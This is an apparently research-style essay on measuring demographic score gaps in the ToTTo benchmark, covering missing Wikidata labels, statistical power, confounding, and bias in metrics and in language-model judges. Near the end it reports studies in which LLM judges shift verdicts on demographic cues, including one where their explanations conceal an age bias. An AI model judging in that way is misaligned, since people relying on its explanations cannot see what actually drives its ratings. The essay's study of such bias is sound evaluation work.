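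Shaik and colleagues write that Wikidata underrepresents every race except white people, but their table shows Black and Asian people above their shares of the world population. Their baseline puts Middle Eastern people at 24.57% of the world, while their citizenship table puts the Middle East at 5.55%. They report 0.00% for African citizens, probably because no country they classed as African was in the top 50. *Filling in the Blanks?* later repeated the main result as 37% of all human entities in Wikidata, but it is 37% of the small minority whose ethnicity is recorded. The figure for all human entities is unknown.

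### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians use Donald Rubin's scheme to distinguish three ways data can be missing. Let Y be a person's ethnicity, X the other facts Wikidata records about them, and M = 1 if the ethnicity is missing.

Ethnicity is missing completely at random if everyone has the same chance of a blank field, as when a computer fault deletes labels by lottery:

P(M = 1 | X, Y) = P(M = 1)

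It is missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance depends only on recorded facts. Editors might fill in ethnicity more often for famous people, but equally often for Black and white people of the same fame:

P(M = 1 | X, Y) = P(M = 1 | X)

Ethnicity data is missing not at random if the chance that a person's ethnicity is missing still depends on that ethnicity after accounting for all the recorded facts. This would happen if editors left the field blank more often for white Americans than for equally famous Black Americans of the same gender and age.

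Kronk first applied Little's test, which checks whether people with different gaps in their records also differ in their recorded facts. The test ruled out that values were missing "completely at random" for all seven properties tested, including gender, citizenship and ethnicity. This result was almost certain in advance, because with millions of people the test detects even trivial differences.

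Next, Kronk drew 200,000 people at random and fitted logistic regressions to estimate the probability that a label was missing. The predictors included the number of Wikipedia articles about the person in different languages, whether the person was male or female, whether they had a citizenship outside the Global South, and whether they were born after 1900. Kronk concluded that gender and citizenship are probably missing at random, and that ethnicity and sexual orientation are probably missing not at random. Kronk doesn't report the regression results or explain which results led to which conclusion.

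Kronk acknowledges that the regressions can't prove this, since proof would require the unrecorded values. For example, suppose 1,000 Americans are alike in every recorded fact, and seven are labelled "African American", four "Euro-American", and 989 have no label, roughly the proportions in Kronk's data. If 636 of them are Black and 364 are white, editors labelled about 1.1% of each group, and the labels are missing at random. If 200 are Black and 800 are white, editors labelled 3.5% of the Black people and 0.5% of the white people, and the labels are missing not at random. Both cases produce the same Wikidata records, so no test on those records can distinguish them.

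Outside knowledge can make one case more believable. The proportion in the American population is much closer to 200 in 1,000 than to 636 in 1,000, which favours "missing not at random". The argument is stronger for a group whose make-up researchers know from another source, such as the members of a parliament or the players in a league.

Even then, the reason for the pattern would be unclear. Editors may skip the field for white people, or books and interviews may mention white people's ethnicity less often, leaving editors without the evidence required by the rule. Kronk leaves it to future work to separate the effects of editors, sources and policy. For sexual orientation, Kronk could at least try assuming that everyone without a label is heterosexual. No similar assumption works for ethnicity because the default differs from place to place. A Nigerian without an ethnicity label, for example,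 could be Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba or a member of one of many other groups.

### ToTTo's labels compared with Wikidata's

People in the ToTTo test set are more likely to have a recorded ethnicity than people in Wikidata generally. About 150 test examples have an ethnicity label, which is at least 4% of the examples about people, since most of the tables are about other things. All these people have an English Wikipedia page, which many people in Wikidata lack, and editors have more sources for well-known people.

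The mix of ethnic groups also differs greatly between ToTTo and Wikidata. African Americans account for 85% of the labelled examples in ToTTo (128 of roughly 150), but 22.4% of the labelled people in Kronk's data. Han Chinese and Ashkenazi Jewish people make up almost a third of those with a label in Wikidata, but at most about 20 examples in ToTTo. Part of the difference is probably because ToTTo uses only English Wikipedia, which favours Americans.

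Women make up 21 of the 128 African American examples (16%), compared with 36.5% of the labelled African Americans in Kronk's data. A random sample of 128 people from a group with 36.5% women would include about 47 women on average and almost never fewer than 30. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, even though larger deviations are possible because several ToTTo examples can come from one person's page.

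The choice of tables is a more likely explanation for the shortage of African American women in the test set. ToTTo takes only pages with suitable tables, and athletes' season statistics are a typical example. Some sports are almost entirely male in Wikidata. Women are 0.60% of the baseball players in Kronk's data but 50.69% of the dancers, whose pages may have fewer such tables. Selecting pages by their tables could therefore exclude many African American women even if their Wikidata items have complete labels.

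The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of labels are five years apart, and editors may have added many African American women in between. Kronk's shares of women by ethnic group may also contain a mistake, because the paper gives identical figures for Bengali people and Bengali speakers (12.6%) and for Arabs and Arabic speakers (14.8%). But an error would have to be very large to bring 36.5% down to 16%. Researchers planning a split by ethnicity therefore can't use Wikidata's overall figures to predict who will be in each group, and have to count the people in the test set itself.

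## What comparisons small and incomplete groups allow

The group sizes in the ToTTo test set limit which differences in quality a comparison could detect. The ethnicity split has 128 labelled African American examples, 21 of them about women, and only seven people fall outside the two gender groups. Researchers can calculate the limits from these counts before running a model.

### The standard error of a score gap

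Even if a model writes equally well about two groups, their average scores will differ a little, because tables vary in difficulty and each group gets a random set of them. The standard error measures how much that gap would typically vary across new test sets drawn from the same source.

Suppose the scores of single examples have a standard deviation of σ in both groups, which is roughly their typical distance from the group's true average. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. Variances also add when one takes the difference between two independent averages, so the standard error (SE) of the gap is

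SE = √(σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂) = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

This formula works for BLEURT but not for BLEU, which pools word counts over a whole group. BLEU needs a different method, such as the bootstrap. A researcher randomly resamples examples from each group with replacement, recomputes both BLEU scores and the gap between them, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of those gaps estimates the standard error.

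### The smallest gap a test would usually find

A standard test treats a gap as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the true gap is zero, this happens by chance 5% of the time. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true gap of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the common convention that power should be at least 80%.

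If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall short of the cut-off about half the time. For 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable difference (MDD) is therefore

MDD = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The table applies this to ToTTo's counts. The 1,000 in the third row is a hypothetical comparison group, and the last row gives the group sizes needed to find a gap of 0.1.

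| Comparison | n₁ | n₂ | SE (in units of σ) | MDD (in units of σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans and a matched subset of US citizens | 128 | 128 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| African American women and men | 21 | 107 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| People outside the two gender groups and everyone else | 7 | 1,000 | 0.38 | 1.06 |
| Two groups large enough to show a gap of 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,570 | 0.036 | 0.10 |

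Mille and colleagues don't report σ for BLEURT, so these figures can't be converted into BLEURT points. For comparison, if raters judge 90% of outputs accurate, σ is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and a gap of 0.35σ is about 10 percentage points. With 128 examples in each group, a test would miss a true gap of five points about three times in four.

Enlarging only the comparison group reduces the minimum detectable difference, but only to a limit. With 128 African American examples and an unlimited number of others, it falls from 0.35 to 0.25. Matching the comparison subset to the size of the African American group, as Gehrmann and colleagues probably did, therefore sacrifices some precision for balance. For the seven people, the minimum detectable difference is 1.06 even with an unlimited comparison group.

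Low statistical power is common in language research. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest detectable improvement for the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. It ranged from 0.11 percentage points for a test set of 390,965 examples to 5.26 points for one of 147. For machine translation, they estimated that 2,000 sentences give about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. All these figures are for comparisons of two systems on the same examples. Comparing two groups of people is harder because the examples differ too.

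*Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) uses Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value without assuming a normal distribution. Its main example is a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is five points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. A researcher would need 11,903 sentences to conclude with 95% confidence that the system is biased, 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, the largest such test set at the time. With WinoBias's 3,160 sentences, the researcher would need to observe a gap of at least 9.75 points.

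The figure of 11,903 sentences is high largely because Ethayarajh set the variance to its maximum, which would require the system to get nearly every sentence wrong. If the system got 20% wrong, the variance would be about a fifth as large, and the same formula would give roughly 2,460 sentences, fewer than WinoBias has. But the formula is lenient in requiring only that an observed gap of five points be distinguishable from zero. If the true gap were five points, about half of all samples would show a smaller gap, which would not be distinguishable from zero.

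Ethayarajh also tested the method on a dataset where the true gaps between ten genres of text were known. With samples of only 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true gap every time. These intervals are wider than a 95% level requires, so the method is safe but calls for more data than necessary.

### Significant and non-significant gaps in small groups

When a small group shows a significant gap, the gap is probably exaggerated. If the true gap is 0.1σ and each group has 128 examples, the test will detect it only about 13% of the time. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 × 0.125 = 0.245σ to be significant, so every significant result will be at least 2.4 times the true gap or have the wrong sign. With the same true gap but seven people against 1,000, a significant gap would be at least seven times the true size, and more than a fifth of significant gaps would have the wrong sign.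 Card and colleagues warn about both errors, which distort the literature if researchers publish only significant findings.

A model may treat two groups differently even when the gap between their scores is not significant. If the observed gap between two groups of 128 were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from −0.245σ to 0.245σ. Smaller groups can produce much wider intervals. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), a study of models that classify heart ultrasound images, the confidence interval for accuracy was 21.1 percentage points wide for white patients and between 66.6 and 100 points wide, the full range of possible accuracies, for other racial and ethnic groups.

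Some groups are too small for a test to detect any difference, however extreme. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the limits for systems that make favourable or unfavourable decisions about people. If 30% of everyone gets an unfavourable decision, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only when at least six members get one. If 90% of everyone does, the smallest group in which the test can detect a disadvantage has 35 members, all of whom must get unfavourable decisions.

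The same arithmetic applies to accurate sentences. A system that is accurate 90% of the time has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of writing seven accurate sentences in a row. Seven accurate sentences about the seven people outside the two gender groups would therefore be weak evidence that the system is especially accurate about them. The same system would have only a 2.5% chance of writing 35 in a row.

The normal approximation behind the 2.8 formula is also less reliable in small groups. Ferrara and colleagues use it only if the group and everyone outside it each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. Otherwise they use a Bayesian model to simulate plausible rates from the counts. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating models by subgroup, likewise switches methods for one of its metrics in groups of 50 or fewer, because the usual confidence intervals contain the true value too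 rarely. The 21 examples about African American women would fall below that limit.

Someone still has to decide what to conclude when the data can't settle the matter. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast an optimist, who presumes that a model performs well enough for every group until the data prove otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. For a group of n examples with observed accuracy m, they calculate

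m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

The optimist compares the upper end of this interval across groups and takes the lowest, and the pessimist does the same with the lower end. If 19 of the 21 sentences about African American women were accurate, the interval would run from 80% to 100%. The optimist's figure for this group would be 100%, since perfect accuracy could not be ruled out, and the pessimist's would be 80%.

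Himmelreich and colleagues worry that the optimist's approach rewards ignorance, since limited data on a group can rarely prove a failure. In their experiments on benchmark datasets, the optimist's measure still tended to rise with more data. But they also trained the models on the extra data, which improved the models. Adding ethnicity labels to a fixed test set doesn't improve the model, so these results offer no reassurance about subset splits.

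*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure called "significant excess", which has a similar weakness. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. An observed gap of 0.40σ between two groups of 128 would have an excess of 0.155σ. The same gap between 21 women and 107 men would have an excess of zero. This prevents false alarms, but a reader can't tell whether a zero reflects a small gap or a small group.

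### Several tables about one person

All these calculations assume that examples are independent, but two similar tables from one person's page are not, because a model that does poorly on one will probably do poorly on the other.

If each person contributes k tables whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. If the 128 examples came from 64 people with two tables each and ρ were 0.5, the factor would be 1.5, and the examples would be equivalent to about 85 independent ones. If both groups had this structure, the minimum detectable difference would rise from 0.35σ to 0.43σ. Neither GEM paper reports how many different people the 128 examples describe.

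The usual remedy is to bootstrap by person instead of by table, so that each time a person is drawn, all of that person's tables are included. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions in the same way, keeping all reworded versions of a question together. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes a correction for such clusters, based on Miller's analysis in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

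### Fifteen comparisons between six continents

Six continents form 15 pairs. If a model wrote equally well about all six and a researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 37% for groups of equal size. It would be 54% if the tests were independent, but each continent appears in five pairs, so the tests share data.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each pair then has to pass at the 0.33% level, which requires a gap of more than 2.94 standard errors. The 2.8 in the formula for the minimum detectable difference becomes 3.8, and finding a gap of the same size takes about 80% more examples. Holm's method recovers some of the lost power. It tests the pair with the smallest p-value at 5%/15, the next at 5%/14 and so on, and stops at the first failure. *evalci* applies Holm's method, or a less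 strict alternative, to every comparison, not only those the user wants to report. This matters for GEM, where Mille and colleagues had 52,640 scores per model to choose from.

Running fewer tests is another way to lose less power. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everyone outside it, then applies the Bonferroni correction. With six continents, this would take six tests instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair.

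Researchers often report a summary, such as the difference between the best and worst group, instead of comparing groups in pairs. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that such summaries are too high on average, because chance makes the groups' scores differ even when their true averages are equal. They simulated 5,000 people, split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six common summaries they tested overstated the differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller.

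If all six continents in ToTTo had the same true mean score and 50 examples each, the highest and lowest observed means would still differ by about 0.36σ on average. Without group sizes or standard errors, nobody can tell how much of the variation Mille and colleagues found between continents is due to chance.

Lum and colleagues found an exact correction for one summary of group differences, the variance between groups. The observed variance exceeds the true variance by the average squared standard error of the groups, so the correction subtracts an estimate of this amount. Confidence intervals need a second correction because bootstrap resampling adds its own chance variation. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people and no true differences, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero. With both corrections, they contained it 99.7% of the time. The corrections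 also changed a conclusion about a model that predicts income from census records. With the uncorrected intervals, the share of high earners that the model correctly identified appeared to differ by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included a variance of zero.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) develops methods for many groups that may overlap, such as women, Black people and Black women. The methods resample the whole test set, recalculate the gap for every group, scale the errors to allow for group size and record the largest. Repeating this many times gives margins of error that should hold for all groups at once. Each resample preserves the overlaps, so the method doesn't lose statistical power by treating the groups as unrelated.

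They distinguish between certifying that a group's results are acceptable and flagging a group with a problem. A false certificate does more harm than a false flag, so for flags they limit only the expected share that are false, for example to 10%. They applied this to COMPAS, software that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, using data on 6,781 people grouped by race, sex and age. The method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Members of these groups who did not reoffend were more likely than average to have received a high-risk rating, by at least five percentage points.

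Certification takes a lot of data. In one simulation, the method certified only 14.5% of the groups that met the standard when the whole test set had 100 examples, and 70.9% when it had 1,600. An audit with 128 labelled examples is therefore unlikely to show that a model has no problem, even if it has none.

### Merging countries and combining categories

Merging countries into continents makes comparisons more precise. If a test set had 12 examples about Kenyans, 28 about people from other African countries and 1,000 about everyone else, the minimum detectable difference from the group of 1,000 would be 0.81σ for Kenyans alone and 0.45σ for the merged group of 40.

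If the 12 Kenyan examples scored 0.7σ above the rest of the world and the other 28 African examples scored 0.3σ below it, the African average would show no gap. That average also depends on the mix of countries, so a test set with fewer Kenyans could show a gap for the same model.

With the corrected variance of Lum and colleagues, a researcher could estimate how much countries differ without merging them, but not which countries do badly. If each country has 12 examples, chance alone produces a variance of σ²/12, or 0.083σ², between the countries' averages, where σ² is the variance of scores within a country. Subtracting this from an observed variance of, say, 0.10σ² would leave about 0.017σ², a standard deviation of 0.13σ between countries. An estimate from 19 countries would still be imprecise.

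Combining attributes, unlike merging groups, makes groups smaller, because each added attribute splits every group again. Himmelreich and colleagues give an example with three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, which makes 2³ × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups. Even if every example in the ToTTo test set described one person with complete labels, 7,700 examples spread evenly over these groups would leave about three for each.

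African American women are therefore among the first groups that become impractical to compare. They make up 16% of the labelled African American examples, already a small group, and an example counts only if Wikidata records both the person's gender and ethnicity. At that proportion, the test set would need about 780 labelled African American examples, six times as many as it has, to include 128 about African American women.

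Separate results for women and for African Americans can't replace this comparison. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), a study of models that predict deaths in hospital, found that averages for single attributes can hide large differences between combinations of them. Across 30 combinations, the share of deaths the model predicted ranged from 33% to 100%. Some of this range is noise from small groups, so the main comparison includes only combinations with at least 100 patients and five deaths. Even a group of more than 100 patients gave an imprecise estimate when only five had died, because the estimate depends only on those five.

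One proposed solution, from Kearns and colleagues, gives small groups less weight by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population before checking whether the gap is acceptable. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data would pass even if the model got every example about it wrong. ToTTo's seven people outside the two gender groups are below that threshold, at about 0.1% of the test set.

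### A comparison group that includes the group itself

GEM compares African Americans with a subset of "all US citizens", which includes African Americans. Let A be the average score for African Americans, B the average for other US citizens, and p the share of African Americans in the comparison group. The average for all US citizens is then pA + (1 − p)B, and the observed gap is

A − [pA + (1 − p)B] = (1 − p)(A − B)

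If p is 0.25, a true gap of 0.40σ between African Americans and other citizens is measured as 0.30σ. Ferrara and colleagues point out that this reduction is negligible for a tiny group, but African Americans may be a substantial share of the Americans in ToTTo.

Overlap also changes the standard error. If the comparison group has N examples, n of which belong to the smaller group, the correct standard error is σ × √(1/n − 1/N). The formula for separate groups has a plus sign instead of the minus, so it gives too large a value. A researcher who misses the overlap will underestimate the gap and overestimate its uncertainty, and both mistakes make a real gap harder to find.

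Comparing the group with everyone outside it avoids the problem if the labels are complete, but ToTTo's labels are not. Suppose the test set had 1,000 examples about US citizens, of which 250 were about African Americans, but only 128 of the 250 had a label. Removing the 128 from the comparison group would leave 872 examples, including 122 about unlabelled African Americans. If the model did equally well on labelled and unlabelled African Americans, the observed gap would be 86% of the true one, compared with 75% if the 128 were left in.

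### Averages when most labels are missing

Unlabelled people cause a more serious problem if the model's performance on them differs from its performance on labelled people. Consider a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of outputs that raters judge accurate. Let s be the labelled share of a group, m the average score of its labelled members and u the unknown average of the rest. The average for the whole group is

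s·m + (1 − s)·u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the group's average must lie between s·m and s·m + (1 − s). With s = 0.3 and m = 0.6, the range is 0.18 to 0.88. Its width is always 1 − s, so a larger test set with the same label coverage would not narrow it. If two groups both have these values, the difference between their averages could be anything from −0.70 to 0.70. BLEURT has no fixed minimum or maximum, so without further assumptions, a group's average BLEURT score has no bounds when labels are missing.

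The range shrinks to a single value if labelled and unlabelled members of the group have the same average score. The averages are the same, apart from sampling error, if the labelled members are a random sample of the group. Ethayarajh's method relies on this kind of assumption. It is designed for a researcher who labels randomly chosen examples, whereas Wikidata's editors choose whom to label for their own reasons.

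The reasons why editors label some people and not others matter only if they are connected with the scores. Editors may label Black Americans more often than white Americans, but this alone would not distort the average score for Black Americans. Labelling mostly famous people would distort it if their tables were easier to describe.

A researcher can instead make a weaker assumption, such as that the average for unlabelled members is within 0.1 of the average for labelled ones. The group's average then lies within (1 − s) × 0.1 of m, which in the example gives a range of 0.53 to 0.67. The researcher can then report how large a difference between labelled and unlabelled members would reverse the conclusion.

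The labelled share, s, is unknown for African Americans in ToTTo because nobody has counted the unlabelled examples about them. In the hypothetical test set with 128 labelled examples out of 250, s would be 0.51. If 60% of the outputs for the labelled examples were accurate, accuracy across all 250 could range from 31% to 80%.

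## Whether a score gap comes from the model, the tables, the references or the metric

The score on one example depends on the table, the sentence the model writes, the reference, and the metric that compares that sentence with the reference. If scores are lower for tables about women than for tables about men, any of these could be the cause, even when the groups are large enough to rule out chance.

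### How the topics of tables create or hide a gap

Suppose a model scores 0.70 on average on tables about sport and 0.50 on all others, and does equally well on men and women within each topic. If 80% of the tables about men but only 40% of the tables about women are about sport, the averages are

Men: 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66

Women: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.58

The subsets differ by 0.40 in their share of sports tables, and scores differ by 0.20 between topics. Multiplying the two gives the full gap of 0.08, so none of it comes from the model.

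Topic can also hide a real gap. If the women had the 80% share and the men the 40% share, and the model scored 0.08 lower on women within each topic, both groups would average 0.58.

Matching removes the gap in the first example by giving both groups the same mix of topics. With 500 tables per group, the men have 400 sports tables and 100 others, and the women have 200 and 300. A researcher can keep at most 200 sports tables and 100 others from each group, and both groups then average 0.63. This discards 40% of the examples. Alternatively, the researcher can use every table by averaging each topic separately and then weighting the topics equally for both groups, which gives 0.60 for both men and women.

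Regression does much the same with an equation:

score = a + b × woman + c × sport + error

Here "woman" and "sport" are 1 or 0 for each table, so b estimates the gap between women and men on tables about the same topic. In the first example, a is 0.50, b is 0 and c is 0.20. If the model instead scored 0.03 lower on women within each topic, the plain averages would differ by 0.11, but b would be −0.03. The equation uses the same gap for every topic, and a researcher who thinks the gap may vary can add a term for women's sports tables.

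Both methods correct only for differences the researcher has recorded. A broad label such as "sport" covers both a quarterback's passing statistics and a gymnast's medals, and those two tables may differ in difficulty as much as a sports table and a list of film roles.

Gehrmann and colleagues matched the ToTTo groups on the share of overlap tables, whose headers also occur in the training data, and planned to match the ethnicity comparison on gender. They didn't match on topic, reference length or the person's fame, although a model may have memorised facts about famous people. The header matching is also coarse, because a set of headers that occurs a few times in the training data counts the same as one that occurs a thousand times. Mille and colleagues noted that overlap between training and test data often affected scores much more strongly and consistently than input complexity, so differences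 in familiarity among the overlap tables could matter too.

Whether to adjust for topic depends on the question. A model that writes badly about dance will write worse sentences about women on average if more of the dancers are women, and explaining the gap by topic doesn't make those sentences any better. The unadjusted gap measures how much sentence quality differs between groups. Adjusting for topic shows whether the model writes equally well about people from different groups when their tables are similar. If a report gives only one of these gaps, readers may mistake it for the other.

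### Differences in how Wikipedia describes people

ToTTo's references and the models' training examples both began as sentences from Wikipedia. In *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, Field, Park and colleagues (2021) looked for differences between groups in 444,045 English articles about living people.

They had the same problem with topics. When they simply compared articles about men with articles about women, the words most typical of men included "season", "League" and "club", because more of the men are athletes. For a fairer comparison, they matched each woman with the most similar man, using the categories that editors attach to articles, such as "Directors of Apple Inc.", and giving rare categories more weight than common ones.

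Counting shared categories favours pages with many categories, but dividing that count by the page's number of categories, n, favours pages with few. Field and colleagues instead divided by roughly 6.5 + 0.3n, which makes the divisor for a page with 30 categories about twice as large as for a page with three, rather than ten times as large. They discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common, which left 64,828 of the 108,915 women.

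They tested the method on groups that should not differ from their matches, such as 1,000 articles drawn at random, so any difference in vocabulary or length would be an artefact of the matching. The corrected divisor gave the best results overall.

After matching, the sports terms disappeared from the top of the list, and "wife" appeared among the words typical of men, as "husband" did for women. The comparisons of article length by ethnicity changed as well:

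| Group | Average length before matching, group and comparison | Average length after matching, group and comparison |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 and 711 words | 943 and 959 words |
| Asian American | 738 and 711 words | 792 and 854 words |
| Hispanic/Latinx American | 973 and 711 words | 1,017 and 1,027 words |

Before matching, all three groups had significantly longer articles than other Americans. After matching, only the articles about Asian Americans differed significantly in length, and they were shorter. Articles about cisgender women were also shorter than those about matched men (669 words versus 792) and had fewer edits. Field and colleagues make no causal claim, since editors, their sources and social inequalities could all produce such differences.

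These measurements cover whole articles, and nobody appears to have measured how far the differences extend to the sentences paired with tables. ToTTo's annotators also deleted every phrase the table didn't support, which would remove many remarks about a person's private life.

Some of the Wikipedia editors' habits could survive the annotators' revisions. Suppose a tennis player's husband is also her doubles partner, and the Wikipedia sentence about her title mentions him by name. The annotator highlights his cell because it supports the sentence, and every model then receives that cell to describe. If editors mention husbands more often than wives in such sentences, the models will too, without lowering their scores.

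Word choice can also contribute to a score gap. If the reference has "the actress" and a model writes "the actor", BLEU counts a mismatch for every n-gram that includes the word. A model that has learned Wikipedia's gendered wording can therefore outscore one that avoids it.

References can also create a gap if they are harder to predict for one group. A footballer's season statistics tend to produce formulaic sentences, while a table of an artist's exhibitions allows more ways to describe the same cells. ToTTo's three references per example allow a partial check. Outsiders could use the development set to score each annotator's sentence against the other two and compare the groups. If the human sentences about women also scored lower, the model would not be the only source of the gap. The check would miss some problems because all three annotators edited the same Wikipedia sentence, so they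 tend to agree on wording.

### BLEURT and other learned metrics

In *BERTScore is Unfair*, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested whether metrics themselves favour some groups. They compared five metrics that count matching words or characters, including BLEU, with five that use pretrained language models, including BLEURT, which was used to measure the published ToTTo gaps.

For gender, Sun and colleagues used 396 pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, and wrote references that repeat the noun instead. For the reference "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help", the two candidate sentences end in "because she needed help" and "because he needed help". The reference doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, so a fair metric would score both alike. After they rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 100 on the dataset, the BLEURT score was 96.8 for the sentence with "she"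 and 87.5 for the one with "he".

They averaged the size of such differences, ignoring their direction. For race, they used 179 pairs in which one word or phrase identified the group.

| Metric | Average difference, gender | Average difference, race |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore, RoBERTa-large version | 6.99 | 2.59 |
| BLEURT, BERT-tiny version | 6.47 | 8.43 |
| BLEURT, BERT-base version | 29.97 | 3.02 |
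| BLEURT, BERT-large version | 27.08 | 4.00 |
| BLEURT, RemBERT version | 20.93 | 4.21 |

BLEURT was the most biased of the metrics that Sun and colleagues tested. They suspect that it picked up additional bias when it was trained on human ratings. Versions of BLEURT differ greatly in gender bias, and Mille and colleagues don't state which one they used for ToTTo.

The 27.08 figure for the BERT-large version overstates the consistent part of the bias. When Sun and colleagues let differences in opposite directions cancel out, 7.92 points remained. These points reflect a preference for stereotypes, such as female nurses and male managers, rather than for men. A correct "she" could lower the score of a sentence about a manager and raise the score of one about a nurse.

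Sun and colleagues' gender test resembles ToTTo in that a correct output with "she" may be compared with a reference that has no pronoun, as in the example of the sprinter Gabriele Becker. If BLEURT associates athletes and politicians with men, it could score correct sentences about women in those fields too low. But a first name, unlike "the nurse", usually indicates gender, which might weaken the effect, and the test doesn't cover that case. Many outputs also contain no pronoun, which would reduce the effect on the average. If one output in five had a "she" that lowered its score by eight points on the rescaled metric, the average for women would fall by 1.6 points.

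Metric bias seems less likely to explain the lower scores for African Americans, at least bias triggered by words that identify a group, because a sentence about a player's rushing yards does not need to mention ethnicity. Names might still affect a metric's scores, and a test that uses pronouns cannot detect that effect.

Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by adding small trainable layers to BLEURT and training them to give equal scores to sentences that differ only in gendered words. This cut the gender difference in the BERT-base version from 29.97 to 10.46, while its correlation with human ratings of translations rose from 0.77 to 0.81.

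Metrics that use no reference can be biased too. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 such metrics, which rate a translation by comparing it with the original. The translations were from English into eight languages in which many nouns and adjectives have masculine and feminine forms. When the English sentence left a person's gender open, most of the metrics scored the masculine translation higher than the feminine one, although both were correct.

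They also tested sentences in which a word such as "her" shows the gender. Ten of the 11 metrics preferred the wrong form more often for women than for men. More information sometimes made the inequality worse. When only the preceding sentence showed the gender, CometKiwi 22 erred in 28% of cases, about equally often for women and men. Adding a translation of that sentence lowered its error rate to 19%, but it then made 6.7 times as many errors for women as for men.

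The problem persists in more recent metrics. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi et al., 2026) used five metrics to score feminine and masculine translations in six languages. The feminine versions averaged between 90.3% and 99.9% of the masculine score. English has few gendered words apart from pronouns and some nouns, so the effect on ToTTo outputs is probably smaller.

For a gender split, anyone with the outputs and references can test the metric directly by swapping the gendered words and first names in each output and its reference, then rescoring the pair. Any change in score must come from the metric, because the model hasn't generated new text.

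### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a large language model to rate outputs. Zaranis and colleagues included GPT-4o among the metrics they tested. When the gender cue was in the sentence itself, GPT-4o failed to score the correct translation higher in 16% of cases, with 1.15 times as many errors for women as for men. When the cue was in the preceding sentence, it failed in 44% of cases, with 2.64 times as many errors for women. They counted ties as errors, so GPT-4o may have given both translations the same score in some of these cases.

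Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had compared and added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the better one. They counted how often a judge that had picked the better answer changed its verdict. Across 18 judges, statements about gender reversed between 9% and 35% of correct verdicts, and statements about race between 13% and 55%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, was near the low end at 10% and 13%. The highest rates came from reward models, which are trained specifically to score answers.

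Not all of these reversals are evidence of prejudice. A judge might mark down an answer about arithmetic for any irrelevant personal remark, including "I am a cyclist". Verdicts also change for no clear reason. Across all 12 kinds of bias in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from the right answer to the wrong one 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. If the added material only misled the judge, the number of switches from wrong to right would be close to zero.

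*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels giving an author's gender had no systematic effect on language models' verdicts, but labels giving the author's age had a strong effect. The models' written explanations almost never mentioned age, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

An average near zero can also hide larger effects in particular texts. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current models rate four self-written texts from 0 to 10, changing only the author's name in the filename. Each model rated each version 152 times. On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored files "from Chen" 0.05 points lower than files "from Sergey". But it scored "Chen" 0.24 points higher on an answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 points lower on a chapter for a general audience. In a subset split, such effects might not cancel out, because the groups differ in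 the topics of their tables.

Zhou and colleagues, Popov and *The Judge Who Never Admits* all vary the information a judge receives about a text's author. A judge of ToTTo outputs instead receives information about the person the text describes, which is closer to what Zaranis and colleagues tested. Their results are therefore a more relevant warning for data-to-text evaluation, even though they come from translation.

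### Isolating the model's contribution

If a gap remains after a researcher has matched the tables and checked the references and the metric, the model is the most plausible source. The published ToTTo results use one metric and match few properties, so they are far from ruling out the other sources. The agreement between the four mT5 models doesn't rule them out either, because a biased metric would affect all four.

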